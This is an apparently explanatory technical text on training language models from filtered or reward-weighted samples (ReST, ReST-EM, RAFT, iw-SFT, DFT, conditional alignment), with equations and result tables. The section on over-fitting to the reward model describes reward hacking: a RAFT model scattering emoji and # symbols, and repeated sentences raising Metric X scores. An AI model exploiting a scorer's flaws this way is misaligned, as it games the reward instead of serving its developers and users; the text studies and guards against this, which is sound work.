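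Best-of-$n$ works badly with an answer check because it keeps a sample even when all of them are wrong. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of batches of eight samples contain no correct answer. From those batches, best-of-8 would add a wrong answer to the training set, while a threshold would add nothing. For open-ended requests, where quality varies by degree, best-of-$n$ has the advantage of keeping every prompt in the training set.

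A developer could also rank all the samples together and keep the best few percent, whichever prompts they answer. Dong and colleagues advise against this when the scores come from a typical reward model. Such a model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine how the scores for one prompt compare with those for another, and a global ranking may select prompts instead of good responses.

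Even with an accurate score, using the same threshold for every prompt can raise the mean reward without selecting better samples. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of translations of two sentences, and all translations of one score 0.9 while all translations of the other score 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 raises the pool's mean from 0.7 to 0.9, but only by removing the harder sentence. The remaining translations are no better than before, so the model has nothing to learn from the selection. A higher mean reward after filtering predicts an improvement only if the mix of prompts stays the same.

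A softer rule keeps some samples below the top. In statistics, rejection sampling means drawing from an easy distribution and accepting each draw at random so that the accepted ones follow a harder distribution. To make each sample's final probability proportional to $\pi(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, the developer accepts it with probability

$$e^{(r(x,y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. With $\beta=1$, a sample one point below the maximum has a 37% chance of acceptance. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the very best samples survive. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2024) treats picking the top few of $n$ as a special case of its own method, and warns that this choice trusts the reward model too much.

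### ReST on machine translation

Generating samples takes a lot of compute, and RAFT selects from each batch only once. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, reduced the compute needed by generating one large pool and training on it several times, each time with a higher reward threshold. They call the generation a Grow step and each round of filtered training an Improve step.

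Their most detailed results are for translation from German to English. A small translation model first learned from human translations and then wrote 100 translations of each training sentence, 16 million in total. A reward model called Metric X scored them all without comparing them to reference translations. The researchers added the original human translations to the pool to keep the model from drifting too far from them. They took the thresholds from a series rising from 0.7 to 0.99, on a scale of 0 to 1. Each Improve step continued training the previous step's model at a lower learning rate, because the kept set shrank and a model can quickly overfit a small set. The average rewards, on a scale of 0 to 100, were as follows.

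| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| All generated translations, unfiltered | 71.9 |
| One generated pool, four filtered steps | 77.8 |
| A second generated pool, three more filtered steps | 83.1 |
| Online RL | 71.6 |

Training on the whole pool added 1.0 point, close to the zero expected from the averaging argument for a model's own samples. The small gain may come from the sampling, which favoured likely words. Filtering the same pool added another 5.9 points. The second pool added 5.3 more, but only 0.8 on a set of English-to-Chinese web text.

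The low score for online RL is weak evidence about the method in general, because it comes from one set-up borrowed from earlier work, with 24 million samples. Lanchantin and colleagues found that fresh samples helped more than a fixed pool. But online RL also lowered the model's BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, by nearly 8 points, while ReST left it unchanged.

For these results, Metric X was used to select the training samples, choose the best version of the model during each step, and measure the outcome. Readers therefore can't tell from the table whether the translations are better or just suit Metric X.

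### Over-fitting to the reward model

Gulcehre and colleagues also asked people to score translations from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST beat the model trained only on human translations, but the raters ranked the versions differently from Metric X. They scored ReST highest with one generated pool, even though adding a second raised the reward further. Plain SFT on the kept samples produced the highest rewards. The raters gave good scores to a version trained using an offline RL loss with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

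Part of the problem comes from choosing the highest of several noisy scores. Suppose each score is the sum of a translation's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of any advantage in score is then error, so if the best of 8 translations scores 2 points above the mean, its true quality is expected to be only 1 point above. Quality still rises with the score in this case, so noise alone doesn't explain why more rounds would lower human ratings. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the reward model becomes less accurate as the translation model's output moves away from the text the reward model was trained on. They found that its scores varied widely for poor translations, probably because it was trained mostly on good ones. Repeating a sentence sometimes raised the score, whatever the quality of the translation.

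A flaw like that can spread very fast. Suppose 1% of samples contain a pattern that the reward model always scores highest. Best-of-8 selection then keeps a sample with the pattern whenever at least one of the eight has it. For a model that copies the kept samples perfectly, the share with the pattern after $n$ rounds is

$$1-0.99^{8^n}$$

which is 8% after one round, 47% after two and 99% after three. With an answer check, faulty solutions in the invented pool never exceed 40%, because the check gives careful ones the same reward. With a graded reward that prefers the flaw, nothing stops it from taking over.

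This happened in an early version of RAFT. The reward model gave higher scores to responses with emoji and the # symbol, and the language model soon wrote them at random places in its responses. Dong and colleagues noticed because the variety of the kept responses fell sharply, and they cleaned or deleted the affected responses before training. An offline filter makes this inspection easy because the developer can read the whole training set before the model learns from it. After each round, the developer can also have people, or a judge with different weaknesses, compare a few hundred outputs with those from the round before. If the training reward rises but their ratings do not, another round with the same scorer will probably do harm. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model between rounds on human ratings of the newest samples, though they did not test this.

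### ReST-EM: more rounds and fewer repeats

Singh and colleagues simplified ReST for problems whose answers a program can check. Their version, ReST-EM, uses a reward of 0 or 1, so raising the threshold would make no difference. They interpret it as a way to maximise a lower bound on the RL objective. They used Google's PaLM 2 models to generate 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from MATH, and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory tasks from APPS, a coding benchmark. They kept the solutions with correct final answers and the programs that passed the test suite.

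They kept at most ten solutions to any problem, which limits the shift toward easy problems. If the model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the cap raises the harder problem's share of the solutions kept for the two from 10% to about 24%. Solutions to harder problems are more likely to have reached the right answer by luck, so the cap also somewhat raises the share of faulty reasoning.

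Accuracy on MATH rose by 5.9 points for the small model and 6.3 for the large one, and on APPS by 5.6 and 6.4 points. Nearly all the improvement on APPS came in the first round. The second round lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval, another coding test, even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model over-fitted the small set of tasks, since APPS has fewer than a third as many as MATH. Unlike over-fitting to a reward model, this can happen even when the tests are perfectly reliable, because a model that sees the same problems in every round can learn their solutions without getting better at new ones. Lambert warns of a similar risk in reusing all the prompts from an earlier SFT stage. Using new problems for each round, or a separate set of problems to decide when to stop, would reduce the risk.

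Several rounds may work slightly better than one large one. For the large model on MATH, Singh and colleagues collected three times as many solutions from the starting model and trained once. Accuracy reached 40.3%, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. The difference is small, and chance seems to affect single runs, since in another test the model did slightly worse with 4,000 problems than with 2,000. Still, the result fits the idea that an improved generator can solve problems that the original one can't.

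STaR and ReST-EM both train a fresh copy of the base model in every round, while ReST continues from the latest version. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on code and found that they performed about equally on APPS, but restarting did much better on HumanEval. Restarting loses little because the new training data carries over the improvements, and it avoids changing the same weights over several rounds. Continuing makes more sense within one ReST pool, where the last and strictest subsets may be too small to train a model on their own.

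### Variety over several rounds

Training on filtered samples can raise the chance that a single attempt is right while lowering the chance that at least one of many attempts is right. For example, a model might start out solving each of 100 problems 30% of the time. With 32 attempts per problem, it would almost certainly solve them all. After training, it might solve 60 of them 90% of the time and the other 40 never. Its success rate with one attempt would rise from 30% to 54%, but its success rate with 32 attempts would fall from nearly 100% to 60%. Later rounds would also be worse, because the model would no longer produce correct samples for those 40 problems to train on.

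Perfect filtering with an answer check would not narrow the model's range of methods, since it leaves the proportions among right solutions unchanged. Finite samples cause some narrowing, because each round can miss rare methods. Sampling at a temperature $T$ below 1, as developers often do, can cause much more, because it raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. Suppose a model uses one sound method for 60% of its solutions and another for 40%. If a temperature of 0.7 acted directly on the methods, the second method's share would fall to 36% after one round and 8% after five. Temperature acts on tokens rather than methods, so this example only illustrates how the effect compounds. Starting from the base model in each round does not prevent the narrowing, because the data already contains the narrower range.

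The experiments on variety are more encouraging than this example. Singh and colleagues measured how often the large PaLM 2 model found at least one right solution in $k$ attempts. The model trained with ReST-EM beat the original at every $k$ they tried, although its advantage was usually largest for a single attempt. When the most common of 64 answers was used as the final answer, it scored 48.8% on MATH, against 44.0% for the original. ReST-EM improved single-attempt success here without reducing success over many attempts. The experiment covered one family of models and a few rounds, so it doesn't rule out losses over longer runs.

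RAFT gives some evidence that temperature matters. Dong and colleagues measured the proportion of distinct words in successive stretches of text, which was 0.597 for the starting model. Training on the best of 8 responses lowered it to 0.581 at a temperature of 0.7 and raised it to 0.605 at a temperature of 1.0. The higher temperature lowered the reward only slightly, from 2.20 to 2.14, and drawing 32 responses more than made up for the difference. In STaR, more random sampling produced worse models, but its check covered only the answer and so passed the bad reasoning that random sampling added, whereas RAFT's reward model scored the whole response. Word counts are also a poor measure of variety in methods of solution, because a model could describe the same approach in many different words.

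### Which generator to pay for

A filter makes cheap generators more attractive, because the developer pays for failed samples but doesn't train on them. Bansal and colleagues estimate the cost of a sample as proportional to the number of parameters in the model that writes it. For a stronger model with $P_S$ parameters and a weaker one with $P_W$, the same budget buys

$$K_W = \frac{P_S}{P_W}K_S$$

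samples per problem from the weaker model, where $K_S$ is the number from the stronger one. Suppose the stronger model solves a certain problem 30% of the time and the weaker one 15%, at a third of the cost. One attempt by the stronger model succeeds 30% of the time, while at least one of three attempts by the weaker model succeeds 39% of the time. With ten and thirty attempts, the figures are 97% and 99%, so the advantage nearly vanishes. The lead of Gemma2-9B over Gemma2-27B in problems solved also shrank with a larger budget, from 11 points to 6.

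The weaker model's samples can also improve the stronger model. Gemma2-27B gained more from the 9-billion-parameter model's solutions than from its own, by about 5.8% in relative terms at the lower budget and 4.3% at the higher one. Bansal and colleagues also compared two commercial models at August 2024 prices, when one solution from Gemini 1.5 Pro cost as much as 35 from Gemini 1.5 Flash. The 35 Flash solutions covered 81% of the problems, compared with 61% for the single Pro solution. Three student models did between 11% and 32% better, in relative terms, when trained on the Flash solutions instead of the Pro ones. Even five Flash solutions per problem, at about a seventh of the price of one Pro solution, produced better student models.

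The solutions kept from the 9-billion-parameter model contained more faulty reasoning than the larger model's, so the filtering formula predicts that students trained on them would use faulty reasoning more often. However, they reached right answers through faulty reasoning no more often than students trained on the larger model's solutions. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the reasoning, so the comparison depends on its accuracy. The main tests used each student's most likely solution, which may hide faults that only a minority of the training samples contain.

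The stronger generator gave better results when both produced the same number of samples, so the weaker one's advantage depends on the budget as well as the filter. When Bansal and colleagues kept every sample, or filtered with a judge model instead of an answer key, which generator was better varied with the models and the set-up. Results on code were also mixed. More attempts do not help with problems that the weaker model can never solve, so a developer should first test both generators on a sample of the hardest prompts. A stronger generator clearly helped in one case in RAFT, where GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, reached a reward of 0.21 by training on the best of its own responses and 0.74 by training on LLaMA-7B's.

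### Filtering in recent pipelines

Recent work often combines filtering with online RL. In *EvolveSearch*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching the web. They split 80,000 questions into ten parts and used one part in each round of online RL, which produced 16 attempts per question. They then filtered these attempts, ran SFT on the original base model with the ones they kept, and started the next round of RL from the resulting model.

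Their filter has three rules. It keeps only attempts that are in the correct format and have an answer that a larger model grades as right. For each question, it keeps the attempt that used the search tool most. From everything collected so far, it keeps the 2,000 attempts with the most tool calls. In the researchers' tests, leaving out any of the rules lowered the results. The last two rules select for many-step work instead of correctness, much like the minimum number of turns that helped in *OpenThoughts-Agent*. They could also teach the model to search when it could answer without searching, the habit that Eisenstein and colleagues penalised.

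After three rounds, the model averaged 76.2% on the four kinds of question it had trained on, while a model trained on the same questions with RL alone averaged 73.8%. On three unfamiliar sets of questions, the averages were 53.7% and 53.2%. The first gap is about as large as chance could produce with 2,048 test questions, and the second is well within that range. The clearest difference came in the third round, when accuracy on familiar questions fell with RL alone but kept rising with the combined method.

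*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) filters parts of a sample. To teach a model to notice and correct its own mistakes, it uses training samples that each contain up to three failed attempts, a check after each one and a final correct solution. Kim and colleagues' model got slightly worse after plain SFT on similar samples. *S2R* leaves the failed attempts in the text but excludes them from the loss, so the model learns to write the checks and the final solution without learning to make the mistakes. With about 3,100 such samples and a later RL stage, a 7-billion-parameter maths model rose from 51.0% to 81.6% on 500 competition problems. That gain comes from the whole procedure, so the contribution of the exclusion alone is unknown.

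Filtering can also make a model overconfident. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main comparison and reports that training for accuracy this way often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The filtering formula suggests that this happens because the filter removes failed attempts, which are evidence that the model should be unsure. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts, the training set contains only the success, and a model that fit this set perfectly would give that solution a probability of 1.

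## Weighting samples by reward instead of discarding them

Weighting keeps the failed samples that a filter would drop. It multiplies each sample's loss by a number that grows with its reward, so a success counts more than a failure. It also preserves differences in reward that are lost in filtering. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 gives translations that score 0.71 and 0.99 the same influence, and gives one that scores 0.69 none.

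### Where the weights come from

The usual weights come from a trade-off. The developer wants a high reward but doesn't want the model to move far from the generator, because the reward becomes less reliable on unfamiliar text. With $q$ for the generator's distribution, the quantity to maximise for a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q)$$

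where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y q(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$, and putting this into the trade-off turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

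The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy therefore multiplies the generator's probability for each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. The softer acceptance rule in rejection sampling is designed to produce the same distribution by dropping samples at random.

SFT can fit $\pi^*$ using only the generator's samples, because the SFT loss for data from $\pi^*$ is

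$$-\sum_y \pi^*(y \mid x)\log\pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[-\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\,\log\pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The developer trains on the existing pool and multiplies each sample's loss by $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$. This is reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal applied to robot control in 2007.

With a final-answer check, a right answer gets $e^{1/\beta}$ times the weight of a wrong one (2.7 times at $\beta=1$ and 7.4 times at $\beta=0.5$). A model that perfectly copied its own weighted pool of maths solutions would produce the following.

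| Kind of solution | Unweighted | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and correct | 30% | 44% | 53% | 60% |
| Right answer through a faulty step | 20% | 29% | 35% | 40% |
| Wrong answer | 50% | 27% | 12% | 0% |

Success rises from 50% to 73% at $\beta=1$ and 88% at $\beta=0.5$. For the weaker generator's pool, it rises from 30% to 54% and 76%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the wrong answers lose all their influence, so filtering is the special case in which the weights are 0 and 1. A very large $\beta$ gives plain SFT. Like filtering, weighting leaves the ratio of careful to faulty solutions at 3 to 2.

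Weighting samples by reward raises the success rate less than filtering does, but a developer might accept this because the model's confidence also changes less. For a problem that the model solves once in ten attempts, weighting raises the probability of a right answer to 23% at $\beta=1$ and 45% at $\beta=0.5$, while filtering raises it to 100%.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes a simpler version that weights each sample by its reward if the reward is positive and by zero otherwise. A sample that scores 0.9 then counts 1.8 times as much as one that scores 0.5. The paper notes that training without negative weights keeps the policy near the generator, which limits progress until the developer draws new samples.

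### Subtracting the average reward

Estimating $Z(x)$ takes several samples per prompt, and simple versions of the method omit it. Prompts with high rewards then get more of the total weight. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of samples for an easy problem that the generator solves 90% of the time and a hard one that it solves 10% of the time. At $\beta=0.5$, the hard problem gets only 20% of the total weight.

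Advantage-weighted regression, a name from a 2019 paper by Peng and colleagues, replaces the reward with the advantage. For a whole sample, this is the reward minus the average reward for the same prompt:

$$w(x,y) = e^{(r(x,y)-V(x))/\beta}$$

Subtracting $V(x)$ divides all the weights for one prompt by the same number, so the target distribution for that prompt doesn't change, but the balance between prompts does. In the example, a right answer now has a weight of 1.2 on the easy problem and 6.0 on the hard one, and the hard problem's share of the total weight rises from 20% to 55%.

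The subtraction also removes the arbitrary constant that a reward model trained on pairs of responses may add to every score for a prompt. Subtracting the average of the whole pool would leave that constant in place and only multiply every weight by the same factor.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for using the average reward as the baseline. Of all the constants $c$ that a developer could subtract from a prompt's rewards, the average minimizes the expected value of $(r-c)^2$, which keeps the training signal as steady as possible. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate of $p$, a right answer has an advantage of $1-p$ and a wrong one has an advantage of $-p$. Using these advantages directly as weights would push the model away from wrong answers, but taking their exponential keeps every weight positive.

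When every sample for a prompt fails, each sample's advantage is zero. Because $e^0=1$, the model trains on these failures at full weight. A developer can avoid this by removing such prompts before training.

### How many samples the weights leave

Strong weights concentrate the training on a few samples. A common measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

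which estimates how many equally weighted samples would give results as stable as the weighted ones. For a pool that is half right with a reward of 0 or 1, it is 82% of the pool at $\beta=1$ and 63% at $\beta=0.5$, and it can't fall below 50%.

Graded scores have no such floor. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, weighting raises the average score by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves a share $e^{-\sigma^2/\beta^2}$ of the samples:

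| $\beta$ | Rise in the average score | Effective samples out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $5\sigma$ | 0.2 standard deviations | 9,608 |
| $2\sigma$ | 0.5 | 7,788 |
| $\sigma$ | 1 | 3,679 |
| $\sigma/2$ | 2 | 183 |
| $\sigma/3$ | 3 | 1 |

Halving $\beta$ from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/2$ doubles the expected gain but cuts the effective sample size to about a twentieth of its previous value. Weighting uses samples about as efficiently as best-of-$n$ selection. Best-of-8 raises the average reward by 1.42 standard deviations and keeps an eighth of the pool, while weights strong enough for the same gain leave an effective sample size of about 13% of the pool.

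### Filtered SFT as a lower bound on reward

Filtering also has a direct connection to the average reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on it. They build on earlier results in RL, and start by writing the policy's average reward in terms of the generator's samples:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

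The ratio $u=\pi/q$ corrects for how much more or less often the policy writes each sample than the generator did. This requires that the generator could have written anything the policy might write. Since $u \ge 1+\log u$ for every positive $u$, and the reward is never negative,

$$J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[r(x,y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[r(x,y)\log\pi(y \mid x)\right] + \text{constant}$$

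With a reward of 0 or 1, only the samples that pass contribute to the last expectation. It then equals the pass rate times the average log-probability of the kept samples, which is what filtered SFT maximises. With graded rewards, the expectation weights each sample's log-probability by the reward itself.

The two sides are equal only if $u=1$ for every rewarded sample, so the bound loosens as the policy moves away from the generator. For the model's own maths pool, increasing the share of right answers evenly from 50% to 75% and then 100% raises the bound from 0.50 to 0.70 and then 0.85. The gap is harmless here because the bound and the true reward rise together.

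Qin and Springenberg give an example where they don't. One lever pays out half the time and another always does. The generator pulls each equally often, so two-thirds of the successful pulls are on the better lever, and a model that copies them earns an average of 5/6. Always pulling the better lever would earn 1, but the bound gets worse beyond the two-thirds mark:

| Share of pulls on the better lever | Average reward | Lower bound |
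|---|---|---|
| 50%, like the generator | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 67%, after SFT on the successes | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.64 |

The filter selects pulls by their results, so it keeps lucky pulls along with good ones, just as it keeps lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. Eisenstein and colleagues' averaging rule addresses this by changing the selection.

### Importance weighting and its results

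Qin and Springenberg's alternative is importance-weighted SFT, or iw-SFT, which tightens the bound during training. They insert a recent copy of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, between the policy and the generator. Applying the same inequality to $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$ gives

$$J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,r(x,y)\log\pi(y \mid x)\right] + \text{constant}$$

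Each kept sample now has a weight of $\pi_{\text{old}}/q$, which is above 1 if training has already made the sample more likely. In the lever example, the first fit makes the better lever twice as likely as the other. If the model fits the weighted data fully each time, the ratio becomes 4 to 1 and then 8 to 1, and the average reward rises to 0.90 and then 0.94. iw-SFT thus has the same effect here as filtering fresh samples in every round, but it reuses the old samples. The policy eventually pulls only one lever, which is ideal here but would reduce variety in a task with several good answers.

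This mechanism does nothing for a perfect copy of the invented maths pool. The check always gives the same solution the same reward, so after the first fit every right solution is twice as likely as before. All the weights are then equal, so the next fit changes nothing.

Long texts also make the weights unstable, because the ratio for a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the recent copy gives each token of a 1,000-token solution 1% more probability than the generator did, the weight is about 21,000. Multiplying the logarithm of each token's ratio by 0.1 reduces the weight to about 2.7. Qin and Springenberg use that factor and also clip each token's contribution.

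They tested the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with 1,000 carefully selected reasoning samples. These were the results on a maths contest, a set of competition problems and a set of hard science questions:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 56.7% | 94.4% | 60.6% |
| iw-SFT | 66.7% | 94.8% | 64.1% |

The AIME has 30 problems, so the 10-point gain is three problems, and the GPQA gain is seven questions out of 198. The weights also differed from those in the theory, because the researchers had no access to the generator's probabilities and used the starting model's instead. The weights therefore favoured the samples that the model was learning fastest, whether or not they were the best ones.

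Their robot-control experiments give better evidence for weighting by quality. They first trained with ordinary SFT on the best 10% of the recorded runs. In a second version, they counted runs in the top 5% twice and those in the top 2% three times. On three simulated walking and running tasks with data of mixed quality, this raised the average score from 57.6 to 63.5, and adding importance weights raised it to 67.2. With data from expert policies, neither change made a clear difference, as expected when all the samples are about equally good. CQL, the strongest specialised offline RL method they compared, still did better on the mixed data, averaging 72.6.

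### Weighting by the model's own confidence

Other recent methods also weight samples, but by the model's probabilities or success rate. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token. This removes the $1/\pi$ factor that appears when SFT is treated as RL, so a very unlikely token no longer dominates training. A token with probability 0.9 keeps most of its influence, while one with probability 0.01 loses nearly all of it.

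On five maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. Wu and colleagues also combined DFT with filtering. They had the model write four solutions to each of 100,000 problems, then trained it on the roughly 140,000 correct ones. SFT on this set averaged 24.0% and DFT 35.4%, compared with 32.0% for an online RL method. The weights must apply to single tokens because the probability of a whole solution is very small. When it was used as the weight, almost no training signal remained and the model averaged 15.8%.

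DFT failed to teach the model new facts. On questions about general knowledge, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces predictions that already have high probability under the model. Tokens that state an unfamiliar fact have low probabilities, so DFT gives them little weight.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces the instability to a feedback loop. DFT gives more weight to text the model already finds likely, which makes that text more likely still and raises its weight again. As this repeats, the effective sample size shrinks and the model drifts. The proposed fix adds a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. On medical questions, Llama-2-7B scored 31.4% before fine-tuning. After training on 10,000 samples, it scored 33.4% with SFT, 29.2% with DFT and 42.0% with the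 anchored version. SFT with a KL penalty reached only 31.0%, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the gain. In maths, the anchored version and DFT scored about the same with 30,000 samples, and the anchored version was ahead with 100,000.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) independently tested both iw-SFT and DFT in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, with less favourable results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long maths solutions, then tested it on AIME maths problems, averaging scores over 32 attempts per problem, and on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions.

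| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 8.8% | 73.9% |
| SFT | 22.1% | 23.0% | 54.4% |
| SFT, lower learning rate | 21.3% | 22.5% | 68.9% |
| iw-SFT | 17.6% | 20.3% | 43.9% |
| DFT | 10.7% | 10.1% | 47.3% |
| Proximal SFT | 19.4% | 22.0% | 73.0% |

Both reweightings did worse than plain SFT on all three tests. The iw-SFT test weighted each token separately, while Qin and Springenberg's main version weights whole samples, so it isn't an exact replication. DFT may have failed because the long solutions were unlike the model's own writing, so many of their tokens would have received little weight. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports mixed results. On GPQA, its importance-weighted version scored 6.0 points above SFT for one model and 0.4 and 3.6 points below it for two others.

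Proximal SFT limits how far each token's probability can rise before the next update of the reference copy. Once the probability is more than 28% above the copy's value (above 0.64 for a token that starts at 0.50), the token stops contributing to the gradient. This limit preserved the model's ability to follow instructions, and with a higher learning rate proximal SFT also matched SFT on the AIME. But taking smaller steps in ordinary SFT recovered about three-quarters of the drop in IFEval score. Proximal SFT treats every sample as equally good, so it needs a separate filter if the pool contains poor ones.

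Wen and colleagues instead give more weight to problems that the model can't yet solve. Their data has one expert solution per problem. The model attempts each problem twice, and the expert solution gets a weight of $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that were right. This weight is the advantage of a right answer, used directly instead of inside an exponential. If both attempts are right, the weight is zero and the problem is skipped for that step.

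Weighting improved modestly on SFT for a 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 79.0% instead of 76.4% on MATH-500 and 32.3% instead of 27.3% on GPQA. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, most of the benefit came from avoiding the harm done by SFT, which lowered its MATH-500 score from 56.4% to 52.2%, while weighting raised it to 57.4%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 24.2% with either method and 36.2% with online RL using eight attempts per problem. Random weights with the same average did worse than weights based on success, so the benefit doesn't come only from smaller training steps. The method needs good expert solutions and a reliable answer check, so it doesn't fix a pool with many bad samples.

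### Writing the reward into the prompt

A developer can also train on every sample at full weight and include each sample's reward in its prompt to indicate how good the sample is. When people use the model, the prompt specifies a high reward.

If rewards are either 0 or 1, a model that perfectly imitates its reward-labelled training data would, when prompted for reward 1, produce the same distribution of answers as filtering. The method is therefore just as vulnerable to lucky successes, and it would also earn 5/6 in the lever example. Unlike filtering, it also trains the model on failures, labelled as failures, so the model can learn from the sound work in them. The method depends on the model learning to use the label.

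Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, compared this method, which they call conditional alignment, with filtering and weighting. They started with an 8-billion-parameter chatbot that had already undergone SFT. They scored about 100,000 responses with a reward model and scaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Filtering kept the responses with positive scores, weighting weighted each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score and $\beta=5$, and conditional alignment placed the score before each response. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to 160 prompts.

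| Training | GPT-4's average rating |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.45 |
| Filtering | 6.05 |
| Weighting | 5.62 |
| Reward in the prompt | 7.06 |
| Online RL | 7.02 |

Human raters also rated conditioning on par with online RL and ranked weighting last, but they preferred filtering to SFT alone. They judged helpfulness and presentation and didn't check whether the answers were true. The offline methods used about 9% as much compute as online RL.

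The comparison is weak evidence about strong weighting. With $\beta=5$, a response one standard deviation above the mean gets a weight of 1.22, and one equally far below gets 0.82. Even a model that perfectly copied the weighted data would score only about 0.2 standard deviations above the pool's average. The pool came partly from the pairs used to train the reward model, so it included responses that people had rejected. The weighted model trained on these almost as strongly as on the good ones, which may be why it did worse than the model it started from. The conditioned model, in contrast, was prompted for a score of 5.0, although most training scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5.

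Asking for a score that rarely appears in the training data is risky, because the data doesn't determine what the model should do. It worked in this case, and the researchers' examples show that the model had learned to use the label. When asked how to improve time management, the model listed useful steps if the requested score was 5, asked a short question back if it was 0, and wrote about an unrelated programming task if it was −5. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source training framework that includes conditional SFT alongside rejection sampling.

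### Choosing a method

Filtering is the better starting point when the reward is reliable and is always either 0 or 1. Weighting leaves some wrong answers in the target, and a reward with only two values gives it no finer scores to use. Weighting makes more sense if filtering would leave too few samples, or if the model's confidence matters as much as its success rate.

Weighting is more useful with graded scores, especially if the pool varies widely in quality. A developer can combine filtering and weighting by removing the clear failures and then giving the best samples extra weight, as Qin and Springenberg did for robot control. Calculating advantages requires several samples per prompt. The developer can choose $\beta$ before training by computing the effective sample size for several values. If a few hundred samples out of 10,000 would carry most of the weight, a larger $\beta$ or a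 cap on the weights is safer. Plain SFT on the filtered samples should still be the baseline, since it earned a higher reward than the other offline losses in the ReST experiments.

Writing the reward into the prompt suits cases where the samples have graded scores, many of them are useful but imperfect, and the developer controls the prompt when people use the model. Before relying on this method, the developer can request several different scores on new prompts and check that quality rises with the requested score. The requested score that produces the best outputs may be lower than the highest score in the pool.

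Importance weighting is harder to recommend because it needs the generator's probabilities, its weights can become unstable, and its advantage over SFT has not held up consistently. If the generator is available, drawing fresh samples and filtering again is a more direct way to achieve the same thing. DFT is worth trying for skills the model already partly has, but not for teaching new facts. If the main concern is that SFT damages other abilities, a lower learning rate is the simplest thing to try first.

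## Giving credit to steps instead of whole samples

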